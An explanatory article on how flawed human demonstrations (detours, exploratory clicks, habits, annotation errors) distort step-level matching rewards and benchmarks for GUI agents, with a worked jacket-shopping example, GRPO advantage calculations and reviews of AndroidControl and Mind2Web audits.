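# Flawed and idiosyncratic human demonstrations as references for step rewards in web and computer-use agents

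## What does it mean to reward an agent for copying a recorded human step?

A web or computer-use agent is a program that carries out tasks in ordinary software through the screen, as a person would. It receives an instruction in plain words and a picture of the current screen, and it outputs an action, such as clicking a point, typing text, scrolling or going back. Most such agents today are large language models that also take in images. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these programs GUI agents, after the graphical user interface (the windows, buttons and menus) they act on. A step is one screen and the single action taken on it, and a trajectory is the ordered sequence of steps in one run.

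Much of the training material comes from people. A paid or recruited annotator does a task while software records it as a sequence of screens and actions, called a demonstration. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project for building computer-use agents, gathered 22,625 trajectories with a tool that runs in the background on the annotators' own computers. The tool logs screen video, mouse and keyboard signals and the accessibility tree (a structured description of what is on the screen), and later processing reduces these logs to a short list of steps. *UI-Mate* (2026) defines a demonstration as a successful run, by a person or a stronger agent, with every mouse and keyboard action and a screenshot before and after each. Only the run as a whole has to succeed, so it can include useless steps.

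Take a small task. A person must find a black jacket under $50 on a shop's website and open its page. The recording has five steps:

1. On the home page, the person clicks "Sale".
2. On the sale page, which turns out to hold nothing but shoes, the person goes back.
3. On the home page again, the person types "black jacket" into the search box, and the results load.
4. On the results page, the person ticks "Under $50" in the column of price filters.
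5. On the filtered page, the person clicks a black jacket at $45, and its page opens.

One could train an agent on this task by letting it act on the live site and rewarding it whenever it ends on the right page. This is slow and risky. The survey by Hu and colleagues puts a single live step at half a second to two seconds, since pages have to load, and some wrong actions, such as an unintended purchase, are irreversible. A reward given only at the end also doesn't show which of the many actions earned it. Training on the recording avoids these problems. The agent sees the stored screen from step 4 and proposes an action, which is scored immediately by comparing it with the person's action, without running the website. The person's action is the reference action for that step, and a reward that is high when the agent's action agrees with it, and low otherwise, is a matching reward.

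### The reward, worked through

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, a training recipe for web and phone agents, spell out a matching reward in full:

> reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × accuracy
>
> accuracy = type × text × location

Every quantity on the right is 0 or 1. Format is 1 if a program can parse the agent's output, with the reasoning and the action each in its expected place. Type is 1 if the agent chose the same kind of action as the person, such as clicking or typing. Location is 1 if the agent's click lands inside the reference element's box, the rectangle around the button or link the person clicked.

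The check compares the agent's text with the person's by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the agent's text. The text factor is 1 if F1 exceeds 0.5. At step 3 the reference is "black jacket". An agent that types "jacket" has fractions of 1 and 1/2, so its F1 is 2/3 and it passes. An agent that types "men's black winter jacket under 50" has fractions of 1/3 and 1, and it fails because its F1 is exactly 0.5. Some actions involve no text or no point on the screen. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reuses this check as a baseline, sets the unneeded factor to 1, so an agent that goes back at step 2 gets full accuracy for matching the action type alone.

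Because accuracy is a product, one failed part reduces it to zero, whereas other reward designs add the parts. *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early system of this kind, sums separate points for action type, click position and text. *HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sums scores for format, type and value, with a maximum of 3. For a click, the value score is 1 − d, where d is the distance between the agent's click and the person's, so the agent earns something for correctly choosing to click, wherever the click lands. The distance term is meant to give finer feedback on aim, which is reasonable because an all-or-nothing score treats a near miss like a wild one. *HalluClear* (2026) combines the two approaches. It gives no action reward if the action type is wrong, and otherwise gives weighted credit for the details.

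To see why the choice matters, suppose that at step 4 the agent proposes three well-formed actions. On a position scale from 0 to 1, the "Under $100" box is 0.03 below the "Under $50" box, and the nearest suitable jacket is 0.40 away.

| Candidate at step 4 | Product reward | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tick "Under $50" (the reference action) | 1.0 | 3.00 |
| Tick "Under $100", just below it | 0.1 | 2.97 |
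| Open a black jacket at $45, already visible in the results | 0.1 | 2.60 |

The last candidate finishes the task one step sooner than the person did, but the product reward gives it 0.1, the same as a wrong filter. The summed reward scores it well below the wrong filter, because that reward measures how close two clicks are on the screen, which has little to do with whether they have similar effects.

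### From scores to training

A reward changes an agent only through a training method, and for matching rewards the usual one is group-relative training, or GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For one recorded step the agent samples a group of candidate actions, commonly eight. Each gets its reward, and the method then asks how each compares with its own group. Candidate k has the advantage

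> Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / (σ + δ)

where rₖ is its reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative one. The full method also limits the size of each update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

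If the three candidates above form a group, the product reward has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.42, so the reference action gets an advantage of +1.41 and the other two get −0.71 each. With the summed reward, the advantages are +0.79 for the reference action, +0.62 for the wrong filter and −1.41 for the jacket, so in this group the summed reward trains the agent to tick "Under $100". The distances are invented, and a different mix of candidates would change the numbers, but in any group, training reinforces actions that score above the group's average.

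Dividing by the spread also cancels the gap between the two reward values when every candidate is well formed and the reward takes just two values. The advantages then depend only on p, the share of candidates that match the reference. A match has advantage √((1 − p)/p), and a mismatch −√(p/(1 − p)). A rare match is therefore reinforced more strongly than a common one. If one candidate in eight matches, its advantage is 2.65; if seven in eight match, each match gets 0.38. If all eight match, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the step. Luo and colleagues filter out such cases in advance by removing examples on which a model's ten trial answers were all right or all wrong.

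Supervised fine-tuning, the older and simpler method, adjusts the model to make the recorded action (and any recorded reasoning) more probable at each recorded screen, without sampling or scoring. It treats every step in the data as a target to imitate, whatever the step's quality.

### Where else the reference action serves

Developers use reference actions in three ways, one of which is to reward agents during training. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example, step-level training with group-relative advantages, in which a rule-based checker gives a lower score to an action that disagrees with the supervision.

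Reference actions also serve as labels for process reward models, which judge whether a single step helps the task and can replace matching altogether. *Guiding VLM Agents with Process Rewards at Inference Time for GUI Navigation* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model partly on human demonstrations. Each human step typically gets the label 1, because experts chose it and it is "assumed to be correct by default". The trained model then scores an agent's candidate actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. In the jacket recording, this labelling would give the clicks on "Sale" and "Under $50" the same label of 1. Labels can also be more selective. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes ProgRM, which picks out key steps from successful trajectories and builds its progress labels from them.

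The third use is scoring agents on benchmarks. Mind2Web, with 2,350 human demonstrations on 137 websites, and Android in the Wild, with 715,142 on phones, let researchers test an agent without a live environment. The agent receives each recorded screen in turn, and its score is the share of steps on which its action matches the recording. Yang and colleagues count a step as a success only if the action's type, text and target are all correct, whereas Hu and colleagues, on Mind2Web, accept any element that the benchmark lists as an acceptable target. A poor reference action here distorts the ranking of agents rather than their training. An agent that goes straight to the search box on the home page fails step 1 of the jacket task and can score at most four out of five, while an agent that copies the person's pointless visit to "Sale" can score five.

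### Two ways for a match to mislead

A matching reward can deny credit to a valid alternative, an action that would advance the task but differs from the reference, such as opening the $45 jacket at step 4. This fault is well known, and He and colleagues list it among the main limits of rule-based step rewards. A matching reward can also give credit for copying a flawed step, one whose reference action does not help the task. For example, an agent that reproduces the click on "Sale" scores 1.0, while an agent that types "black jacket" scores 0.1.

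The usual formal treatment allows for only one of these faults. Yang and colleagues write A* for the set of actions that correctly advance the task from a given screen, and they assume that the recorded action always belongs to A*. Under that assumption, an action that matches the recording is valid, while one that differs may or may not be. Positive feedback is then reliable and negative feedback ambiguous, and they call a reward with this property partially verifiable. But if the recorded action lies outside A*, the agent is rewarded for copying an unhelpful action, so positive feedback is unreliable too. They describe human-collected trajectories as "inevitably noisy" and filter theirs before training, so they do not believe the assumption holds for raw data.

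Both faults occur when the recorded step is flawed. An agent that copies the step gets full credit, while any action that would have helped gets almost none because it differs from the reference. Flawed steps are therefore the more serious case and the main concern from here on. Valid alternatives matter mainly as the actions the agent should have taken instead.

### Detours, exploratory clicks, habits and errors

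People depart from the best path in several ways, and they do not all produce flawed steps.

A detour is a run of recorded steps that leaves the useful path and later returns to it. Steps 1 and 2 of the jacket recording form one. Only step 1, which opens a page of shoes, is flawed. Step 2 goes back, which is sensible from that page and useful for an agent to learn. Deleting the whole detour would remove this useful step along with the flawed one.

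An exploratory click is an action taken to find out what an element does or where something is. *On tangible user interfaces, humans and spatiality* (2025), an essay on interface design, distinguishes pragmatic actions, which move straight towards a goal, from epistemic or trial-and-error actions, which improve a person's understanding of the task. Epistemic actions often bring the goal no closer, though they sometimes reveal a shortcut. Suppose the shop hides its filters behind an unlabelled icon, and a person clicks it to see what it does. If the click opens the filters, it is exploratory but also makes progress. It is a flawed step only if it opens something irrelevant, such as a newsletter form. The visit to "Sale" may also have been exploratory, if the person wanted to see whether jackets were on offer there. One click can be both a detour and exploratory, because "detour" describes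 the shape of a run and "exploratory click" describes the purpose of an action. The recording doesn't capture that purpose.

A habit is a person's recurring way of doing something that could be done in other ways. One shopper always filters by price, while another always sorts from cheapest to most expensive and scrolls, and both get the jacket. *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, contains a case that looks like a habit. The annotator went through a menu called the App Launcher, while an agent working without the demonstration clicked the "Report" tab. *SCUBA* describes the human demonstration as correct but not necessarily optimal. A single recording can't establish that this was a habit, because a habit takes repetition. A habit may be efficient, harmless or wasteful, and it is a flaw only where the action does nothing for the task.

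An annotation error is a reference action that is wrong. The annotator may have ticked "Under $100" by mistake, or may have ticked the right box while the software recorded the click a few pixels too low, inside the neighbouring box. The agent's reward is the same in both cases.

Engineers who check trajectories use coarser categories. *CUARewardBench* (2025) reprints the OpenCUA project's instructions for a model acting as judge. The judge marks a step redundant if it is unnecessary or unrelated to the task, such as a click on an irrelevant place or a needless scroll, and incorrect if it is related to the task but doesn't produce the expected change. By that rule, the click on "Sale" is probably redundant and the accidental click on "Under $100" incorrect. A matching reward gives 1.0 for copying either click.

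## What flaws do recorded demonstrations contain, and how common are they?

Two research groups have estimated how often a recorded action is wrong, both using AndroidControl, a collection of phone recordings. Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024), who gathered it, report in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* that twenty paid annotators recorded 15,283 demonstrations in 833 Android apps over a year. Each had several weeks of training, with personal feedback on their recordings. An annotator first wrote down a task, then operated a real phone through a web page, choosing from eight actions such as clicking, scrolling and waiting. Before each action they typed what they were about to do, for example "set the hours to 6". They were told to avoid anything unnecessary or unrelated to the task, and at the end they tagged the recording as successful, failed or infeasible.

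One would expect few errors from such a procedure. Both audits found many, although their figures are harder to interpret than they look.

### Two audits of AndroidControl

Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, consider about 30% of the benchmark flawed. They selected the samples that three strong agents all failed, had a language model diagnose each one, and asked human experts to check a large random sample of the model's corrections. They report that 37.63% of samples have wrong reference actions, 24.13% have unclear tasks, and 8.12% have several valid actions, only one of which the benchmark accepts.

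Their example of a wrong reference comes from the art app Artsy. The task is to find art related to literature, and the screen already shows the search results. The reference action is a left swipe with no target element, which doesn't advance the task. The corrected version accepts a click on one of the results instead. The reason for the swipe is unclear. AndroidControl's own list of actions includes scroll but not swipe, so a later conversion evidently produced the label, perhaps with the direction reversed. Alternatively, the annotator may have scrolled a row of results sideways to see more, or touched the wrong spot.

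The percentages don't reconcile. The three shares add up to 69.88%, and Leung and colleagues write that the faults affect over 70% of AndroidControl samples, yet they also put the flawed part of the benchmark at about 30%. These can't both be shares of the same total. One possibility is that the three shares refer only to the suspect pool, meaning the samples that all three agents failed. If that pool makes up about 30% of the benchmark, the figures for the whole shrink accordingly:

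| Fault | Share as printed | Share of the whole benchmark, if the printed figure refers to a suspect pool of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference action | 37.63% | 11.3% |
| Unclear task | 24.13% | 7.2% |
| Several valid actions | 8.12% | 2.4% |
| Total | 69.88% | 21.0% |

The diagram of their procedure has labels for about 30% and about 20% of all samples, which fits this reading, but the text never confirms it. This reading would make roughly one reference action in nine wrong, rather than more than one in three. The lower figure seems more likely, so 37.63% shouldn't be quoted as AndroidControl's error rate without mentioning this uncertainty.

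Either figure could also be too low, because the suspect pool leaves out every flawed step that any of the three agents reproduced. One of them, InfiGUI-R1, had trained on more than 31,000 original AndroidControl samples. If it had learned a common flaw from them, its action would have matched the flawed reference, and the step would not have been reviewed.

Yang and colleagues estimate that errors in action type and coordinates affect roughly 20% of the same dataset. They took 500 samples drawn by another project and had a model compare each recorded action with the annotator's typed description of it. The model kept 398 and rejected 102, or 20.4%, which is presumably the basis for the estimate. If the 500 were drawn at random, the true rejection rate would likely be between 17% and 24%, accounting only for sampling error.

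The model's rejections may be wrong, however, and one feature of the dataset probably inflates the count. When a typed description covers more than one action, Li and colleagues repeat it for each one. For example, "Set the hours to 6" might take one click to open the clock face and another to select the number. The first click doesn't set the hours, so a strict checker could reject it even though the annotator did nothing wrong.

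The 20% and the 21% count different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the two audits agree. Yang and colleagues count only wrong actions and positions, and the closest counterpart in the other audit is the 11% of wrong references. It is also unclear how much the two sets of bad steps overlap, since the two checks are sensitive to different faults.

### Which faults each audit can detect

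Yang and colleagues' check catches actions that the annotator didn't intend, but it passes actions that were intended but useless. Under AndroidControl's rules, the jacket shopper would have typed something like "open the sale page" before clicking "Sale". That step would pass because the description matches the click, even though the click led to a page of shoes. If a shopper typed "tick under $50" and then clicked "Under $100", the step would fail because the two don't match.

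Leung and colleagues judged the action against the task, so they can also catch a useless action that the annotator took on purpose. The table shows what each design should detect. The second column assumes that the step was in the suspect pool.

| Fault in the recording | Action against typed description (Yang and colleagues) | Action against task (Leung and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Detour or unhelpful exploratory click | Missed, if the description is truthful | Caught as a wrong reference |
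| Slip of the hand | Caught | Caught as a wrong reference |
| Misplaced coordinates | Caught | Caught as a wrong reference |
| Harmless habit | Missed | Perhaps caught as several valid actions |
| Vague task | Missed | Caught as an unclear task |

Neither audit separates human slips from recorder errors, and the second audit's "wrong reference" category includes both, along with detours and exploration. The distinction matters for data collection because better instructions to annotators won't fix a faulty recorder. Neither audit gives a rate for detours. On the lower reading, the detours found in Leung and colleagues' review are an unknown part of 11%.

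Li and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity when they prepared the data for training. The recording stores where a click landed, and they look up which on-screen element contains that point. When no element does, they say the annotator may have touched an empty area, which is a human error, or the element may be missing from the accessibility tree, which is a technical one. In either case, they drop the step as a training target but keep it in the history of earlier actions.

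Individual annotators' habits are even harder to identify, because that requires comparing many recordings by the same person, and the fields that Li and colleagues list for the public dataset don't include one for the annotator. Twenty people made 15,283 recordings, an average of 764 each, so one person's habits could affect about 5% of the data.

The second audit treats vague instructions as a separate problem. In one of its examples, the task is to "get inspiration" from a certain artist's literature artwork in the app DeviantArt, and the reference action is a click on the search section. That click may have been sensible for the annotator, who knew what they had in mind, but an agent has only the instruction to go on. The step needn't be flawed by the definition used here, but a reward for matching it still trains the agent to guess the annotator's intention. Li and colleagues had asked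 for descriptions detailed enough to leave no ambiguity, but evidently asking wasn't enough. They also deliberately left typing errors in the instructions, since real users make them too.

The category of several valid actions may partly reflect data formats. In its example, a search for a venison goulash recipe, the reference action is to type the text, but the agent may first click on the search bar, which the reviewers call equally valid and even necessary. People hardly differ in how they do this, so the mismatch could arise because some formats store the click and the typing as two actions and others as one. Li and colleagues merge the two for their own agent.

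### When the recorder is at fault

Desktop recordings go through more processing than AndroidControl's, where the annotator picked each action from a list. A typical task in *OpenCUA* produces thousands of raw mouse and keyboard signals. *OpenCUA* merges runs of key presses into text, combines small wheel turns into one scroll, and keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement. Hesitation therefore leaves little trace when a person moves the pointer over three menus before choosing one, but if the person opens each menu to look, each click becomes a step with a reference action.

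Each action also needs a screenshot from just before it. If the software captures the screenshot at the moment of the click, the pointer is already on the correct button. An agent can then score well by clicking wherever the pointer is, which doesn't work in live use because nobody has moved the pointer to the target. To avoid this, the OpenCUA team goes back to before the mouse began to move and takes the last visibly different frame.

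*UI-Mate* reports the same leak in its human recordings, sometimes through the highlight that appears when a pointer hovers over a button. It also reports inconsistent labels and screenshots of half-drawn screens, but gives no rate for any of these flaws. When a screenshot leaks the answer, the reference action itself is still correct. Neither kind of audit described above would catch the leak, because the action matches its description and the visible answer makes agents less likely to fail.

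When an annotator has to wait for a page to load, AndroidControl records the wait as an action in the demonstration. Whether waiting was the right choice depends on how far the page had loaded, which the task description doesn't mention and the screenshot may not show. Li and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model, given only the overall task, chose the right type of action for 68.6% of recorded waits and 88.1% of clicks. They attribute the difficulty with waits to users seldom mentioning them in their instructions. A temporarily slow connection probably caused some of these waits, and no agent could have predicted that.

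### Collection rules shape the recordings

The number of flawed steps in a dataset depends heavily on what its makers asked for. The OpenCUA team wanted natural behaviour and encouraged complicated workflows across several applications. It required tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected those with fewer than 5. The released recordings average 18.6 steps, compared with 5.5 in AndroidControl.

A minimum length gives an annotator whose task takes twelve steps a reason to add a few more, and needless steps are the easiest to add. The published figures don't show how often that happened. The manual review offered limited protection, because the reviewers graded tasks for the clarity of the goal, diversity and complexity. A recording with needless steps could still score well on all three if the task was interesting.

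The team also dropped the usual requirement that every step be correct. Earlier projects required "gold" trajectories without mistakes, which the team believes give a model no examples of noticing an error and recovering from it. The team therefore deliberately left wrong and redundant steps in the data. A model judge marks these steps, and the team doesn't train its own agent to produce them. Without this safeguard, rewarding an agent for matching every step of the raw recordings also rewards the mistakes.

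The argument for keeping mistakes is good when agents learn from the recordings as experience, but much weaker when the recordings are used as a reference for grading an agent's steps.

### How Mind2Web made and checked its web recordings

Web recordings have had less scrutiny than phone recordings. Yang and colleagues give an error rate for AndroidControl, but they criticise their web data for listing earlier actions as symbols instead of ordinary sentences. The best evidence on flaws in web data comes from the collectors' own checks. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) describe theirs in detail in *Mind2Web*.

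They hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and accepted only people with at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98%. Candidates had to pass a questionnaire and a series of test demonstrations. The recording then went as follows:

1. The annotator explored the website and practised the task with the recorder off, closing any pop-up windows on the way.
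2. They went back to the home page and reset whatever they had changed.
3. With the recorder on, they clicked an element. The tool highlighted it but blocked the click.
4. In a separate window they chose what to do with the element, such as clicking it or typing into it, and the tool carried this out. If they had picked the wrong element, they chose "Ignore".
5. At the end they reread the task description and could change it.

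The practice run keeps exploratory clicks and detours out of the recording, since the jacket shopper would have found the page of shoes before the recording began. The two-part action lets people cancel a mistaken action before it takes effect. Payment may also have helped, because annotators earned $0.80 for each approved demonstration regardless of its length, so they had no reason to pad it.

The research team then checked every demonstration, with one member reviewing each and the first author deciding doubtful cases. They threw out 61 of 2,411 tasks. Even after a rehearsal, 187 of the remaining 2,350 demonstrations (about 8%) contained unnecessary steps, which the team removed. They also reworded 390 task descriptions. The unnecessary steps were a small share of all steps. The dataset has about 17,000 steps, at an average of 7.3 actions per task, so one removed step in each of the 187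 demonstrations would be about 1%.

That 1% is a rough guess at best, because Deng and colleagues count demonstrations, not steps. Some of the clicks they removed also weren't human errors, such as those that closed advertisements and those on a particular item when the task was only to reach the search results. The number of errors the reviewers missed is unknown and can't be reliably inferred from the number they corrected.

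Reviewers reworded 390 task descriptions, about 17% of the tasks. When a description and a recording disagreed, they could change the description to fit the actions, which saves a usable recording but can also hide a mistake. Suppose the jacket shopper ticks "Under $100" by mistake and finishes the task. If a reviewer changes the task to "find a black jacket under $100", every step becomes correct, and no later audit will find the mistake. This is fine for a step reward, since the agent sees the new description, but it makes the finished dataset of little use for estimating how often people err.

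Clean recordings also have drawbacks. Annotators could act on the site only through the recording tool, which let them click, type, hover and press Enter but had no browser back button. The tool could not have directly captured the second step of the jacket recording, going back from the wrong page, so the dataset offers little guidance on how to recover from a mistake. Rehearsal also gives annotators knowledge that the agent lacks. They may go straight to an obscure menu that nothing on the home page points to, making the reference action efficient and correct but hard to justify from what the agent can see.

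Deng and colleagues add that Mechanical Turk workers are probably better than average at using the web. If so, their recordings would understate how much ordinary users wander, even without the rehearsal.

One fault in Mind2Web's labels comes from the structure of web pages rather than from human error. A button often contains a separate text element, and clicking either has the same effect, but the recording includes only one. Deng and colleagues wrote rules to find equivalent elements and checked 100 cases by hand. *ScribeAgent* (2024) still reports that some of its agent's choices were marked wrong because they were deeper in the page's structure than the recorded element, although they had the same effect.

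Annotators still rehearse before recording. For *Back to Basics* (2026), six annotators recorded 369 tasks on imitation websites, such as a copy of a translation service. They explored each site freely before recording, and then drew the task as a diagram of its parts. A reviewer could approve a recording, delete it or ask for a new one.

### How far people stray from the shortest path

All these counts depend on somebody's judgement that a step is bad. Comparing a recording's length with the shortest way of doing the task would avoid this. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides an optimal trajectory, worked out by hand and cross-checked, for each of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, a widely used test of computer-use agents. It compared 16 agents with these trajectories and found that even the best took significantly more steps.

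*cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, compares agents with human reference trajectories that people constructed to be optimal. These trajectories show how well a careful person can do with time to plan and check, rather than how an ordinary annotator behaves on a first attempt. The comparison shows that agents take unnecessary steps, but it doesn't show whether annotators take fewer, although the name "human reference trajectories" may suggest that they do.

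The same trajectories could be used to find out, by asking ordinary users to do the 369 tasks without rehearsal and counting their extra steps. The experiment would be inexpensive by the standards of this field, but the result would need careful interpretation, because an extra step isn't necessarily a flawed one. The jacket recording has five steps, and two would have been enough: a search and a click on the $45 jacket already visible in the results. Three of the five steps (60%) are therefore surplus, but only one (20%), the click on "Sale", was flawed.

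## What does the agent learn when the recorded step is a detour or a mistake?

Yang and colleagues can treat a match as proof of a valid action only because they assume that the recorded action always advances the task. The click on "Sale" breaks that assumption, and an agent that copies it earns a reward for a useless action.

The share of an agent's matches that copy wrong steps depends on the agent as well as the data. Suppose 11% of references are wrong, as on the lower reading of the AndroidControl audit, and an agent matches 60% of the sound references but only 20% of the wrong ones. About 4% of its matches then copy wrong steps. If it matches both kinds equally often, the share is 11%. The 60% is close to what Yang and colleagues report for their trained agents on a corrected version of AndroidControl. The 20% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured it.

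### Eight attempts at the first step

Suppose the agent samples eight well-formed actions on the shop's home page. Two click "Sale", four type "black jacket" into the search box, and two scroll down. The clicks on "Sale" get a reward of 1.0 and the other six actions get 0.1. The mean reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. Under group-relative training, each click on "Sale" therefore has an advantage of +1.73, and each other action has an advantage of −0.58.

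Training therefore makes the useless click more likely and the correct search less likely. Since four of the six mismatches are searches, searching receives two-thirds of the penalty. An agent that already favours the right action is penalised for it more often than an agent that scrolls at random.

If only one of the eight samples clicks "Sale", it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If none does, the agent learns nothing from the step. If the agent takes an action 2% of the time, the chance that none of the eight samples includes it is 0.98 to the eighth power, or about 85%. So in most groups, a flaw that the agent would hardly ever commit only wastes the samples.

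### Why supervised fine-tuning behaves differently

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't wait for the agent to produce the recorded action. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show how closely it is nonetheless related to a matching reward. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the recorded answer's log-probability. One can obtain the same gradient, on average, by sampling answers from the model, keeping only those identical to the recorded one, and dividing by the model's probability of producing it:

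> supervised update = average over samples of: match × (1/π) × ∇ log π

Here π is the model's probability of the sampled answer, and match is 1 if that answer equals the recording and 0 otherwise. The factor 1/π compensates for how rarely the model samples an unlikely answer. If a click on "Sale" has a probability of 2%, the factor is 50. *GFT* (2026) contains the same derivation and treats supervised fine-tuning as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning.

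A simplified calculation, which treats each action as a single choice, compares how strongly the two methods push on the recorded action's raw score, the number that the model turns into a probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the push is 1 minus the action's current probability, as the gradient in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) implies. In group-relative training with a two-valued reward, it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of samples in the group that match the recorded action. The last column averages this second value over all possible groups of eight samples.

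| Current probability of the flawed action | Groups of eight without a match | Push in supervised fine-tuning | Average push in group-relative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 90% | almost none | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Values in the last two columns can be compared within a column but not between columns, because developers use different learning rates for the two methods. Yang and colleagues, for example, use one ten times smaller for reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model hardest towards the flaws it is least likely to produce. Group-relative training pushes more than seven times as hard towards a flaw with a 25% probability as towards one with a 2% probability. So a matching reward mostly amplifies flaws the agent already tends towards, whereas supervised fine-tuning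 can also teach it flaws it would almost never have shown.

This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The first, that the agent's tendencies can be taken as given, often fails because the usual recipe applies supervised fine-tuning and then the matching reward to the same recordings. Yang and colleagues, for example, draw their 40,000 reinforcement-learning steps from the 81,000 they used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could raise the probability of clicking "Sale" from 2% to 25%, and the matching reward would then raise it further.

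The 85% also applies only to a single group of eight samples. With 64 samples, 27% of groups would miss the action. With eight samples and ten passes over the data, the chance of at least one match is about 80%, even if the agent doesn't change between passes.

The reward must be all-or-nothing, too. A summed reward that gives partial credit for nearness distinguishes between samples even when none of them matches the recorded action. If the link next to "Sale" is "New in", a click on it scores higher than a click on the distant search box, and the agent drifts towards the flawed click on "Sale" without ever having made it. The reward for format is a smaller exception. If seven samples are well formed and the eighth can't be parsed, their rewards are 0.1 and 0, and dividing by the spread turns this difference into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. The agent then learns to write parseable actions,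 which is harmless.

Agents can reproduce some human flaws more easily than others. A shopper on a budget opens "Sale" because jackets might be there, and a model trained largely on what people write may well do the same. It has no similar reason to click "Under $100" when the task sets a $50 limit. If that label came from a slip of the hand or a misplaced coordinate, all eight samples will probably tick "Under $50", and the agent will learn nothing from the step. Under a matching reward, plausible detours and exploratory clicks are therefore likely to do more harm than arbitrary errors. Needless waits may be even worse, because the agent can match them just by choosing the same type of action.

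### What happens with wrong answers in mathematics

The best evidence on flawed labels in group-relative training comes from mathematics, where the label is a final answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. Formally, an inactive label is one the model has zero probability of producing. A language model gives almost any output some small probability, so in practice wrong labels differ in how likely the model is to produce them.

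They trained a small language model on 800 problems and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the answers. For inactive noise, they replaced the right answer with a string the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced it with a wrong answer the model had just given. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of other subjects. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics tests and 27.7 on the others.

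| Wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active noise does more damage in every row, as the calculation above predicts, but the size of the gap is erratic. In mathematics it is 6.3 points at 10% noise, less than 2 points from 30% to 70%, and 14.5 points at 90%. Training on active noise left the model worse than it started only in that last case. *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework, reports the same comparison and the same sharp fall at 90%. The largest gains it reports from correcting the labels match the earlier ones to the decimal, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

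In the same experiment, the model's most frequent answer became more accurate early in training, on the mislabelled problems as well as the clean ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to shared parameters, since learning to solve one problem properly helps with others. By the same reasoning, recordings in which other shoppers search straight away should make searching more likely here too. Their analysis assumes that the right answer starts out more probable than the wrong one and that wrong labels stay below a certain share. I would be cautious about extending it to a detour that most annotators take, because few recordings would then show the better step.

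Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training a model only on wrong answers gave 8.5% to 10% lower accuracy than training on clean data. Earlier work had found that models learn well from wrong answers alone, but 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers behind that finding were either right or could not be ruled out as right. Zhu and Kang removed those answers and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems.

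The wrong answers came from the base model's own mistakes, so they were active in the sense above. During training, the model's average reward was 149% higher than on clean data because it was rewarded for errors it already tended to make. Its answers also became less varied, and given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". For an agent trained on recorded steps, a high matching reward can likewise mean that the agent and the annotators share bad habits.

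One of their results fits the theory less well. When they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, the model ended up 6.7% to 27.8% below where it had started. Such labels should have almost no effect, because a model should rarely match a random number. A likely explanation is that it matched some by chance. In their groups of sixteen, a single lucky match has an advantage of +3.87, and the reasoning that led to it is bound to be bad. Rare flaws can therefore do harm even if most groups miss them.

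Zhu and Kang also tested human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which annotators translated questions into database queries, and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The reward compared the results of the agent's query and the annotator's, which is similar to matching a recorded action. But 62% is far above either estimate for AndroidControl, and in their mathematics experiments, 10% wrong labels lowered accuracy by only 1.5%.

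### Entering a detour and leaving it

A detour spans several steps whose labels differ in quality, whereas a mathematics problem has one label. At each step, the agent also sees a history of earlier actions from the recording.

| Step | Screen | Recorded history | Label | Quality of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home page | Empty | Click "Sale" | Bad |
| 2 | Page of shoes | Clicked "Sale" | Go back | Good for this screen |
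| 3 | Home page | Clicked "Sale", went back | Type "black jacket" | Good, but tied to an unusual history |

The step that enters a detour is a bad label, but the step that leaves it is often a good one. Some exits are poor, though. A person might browse three more pages of shoes before giving up, and each of those clicks is another bad label. Someone else might close the browser and start again.

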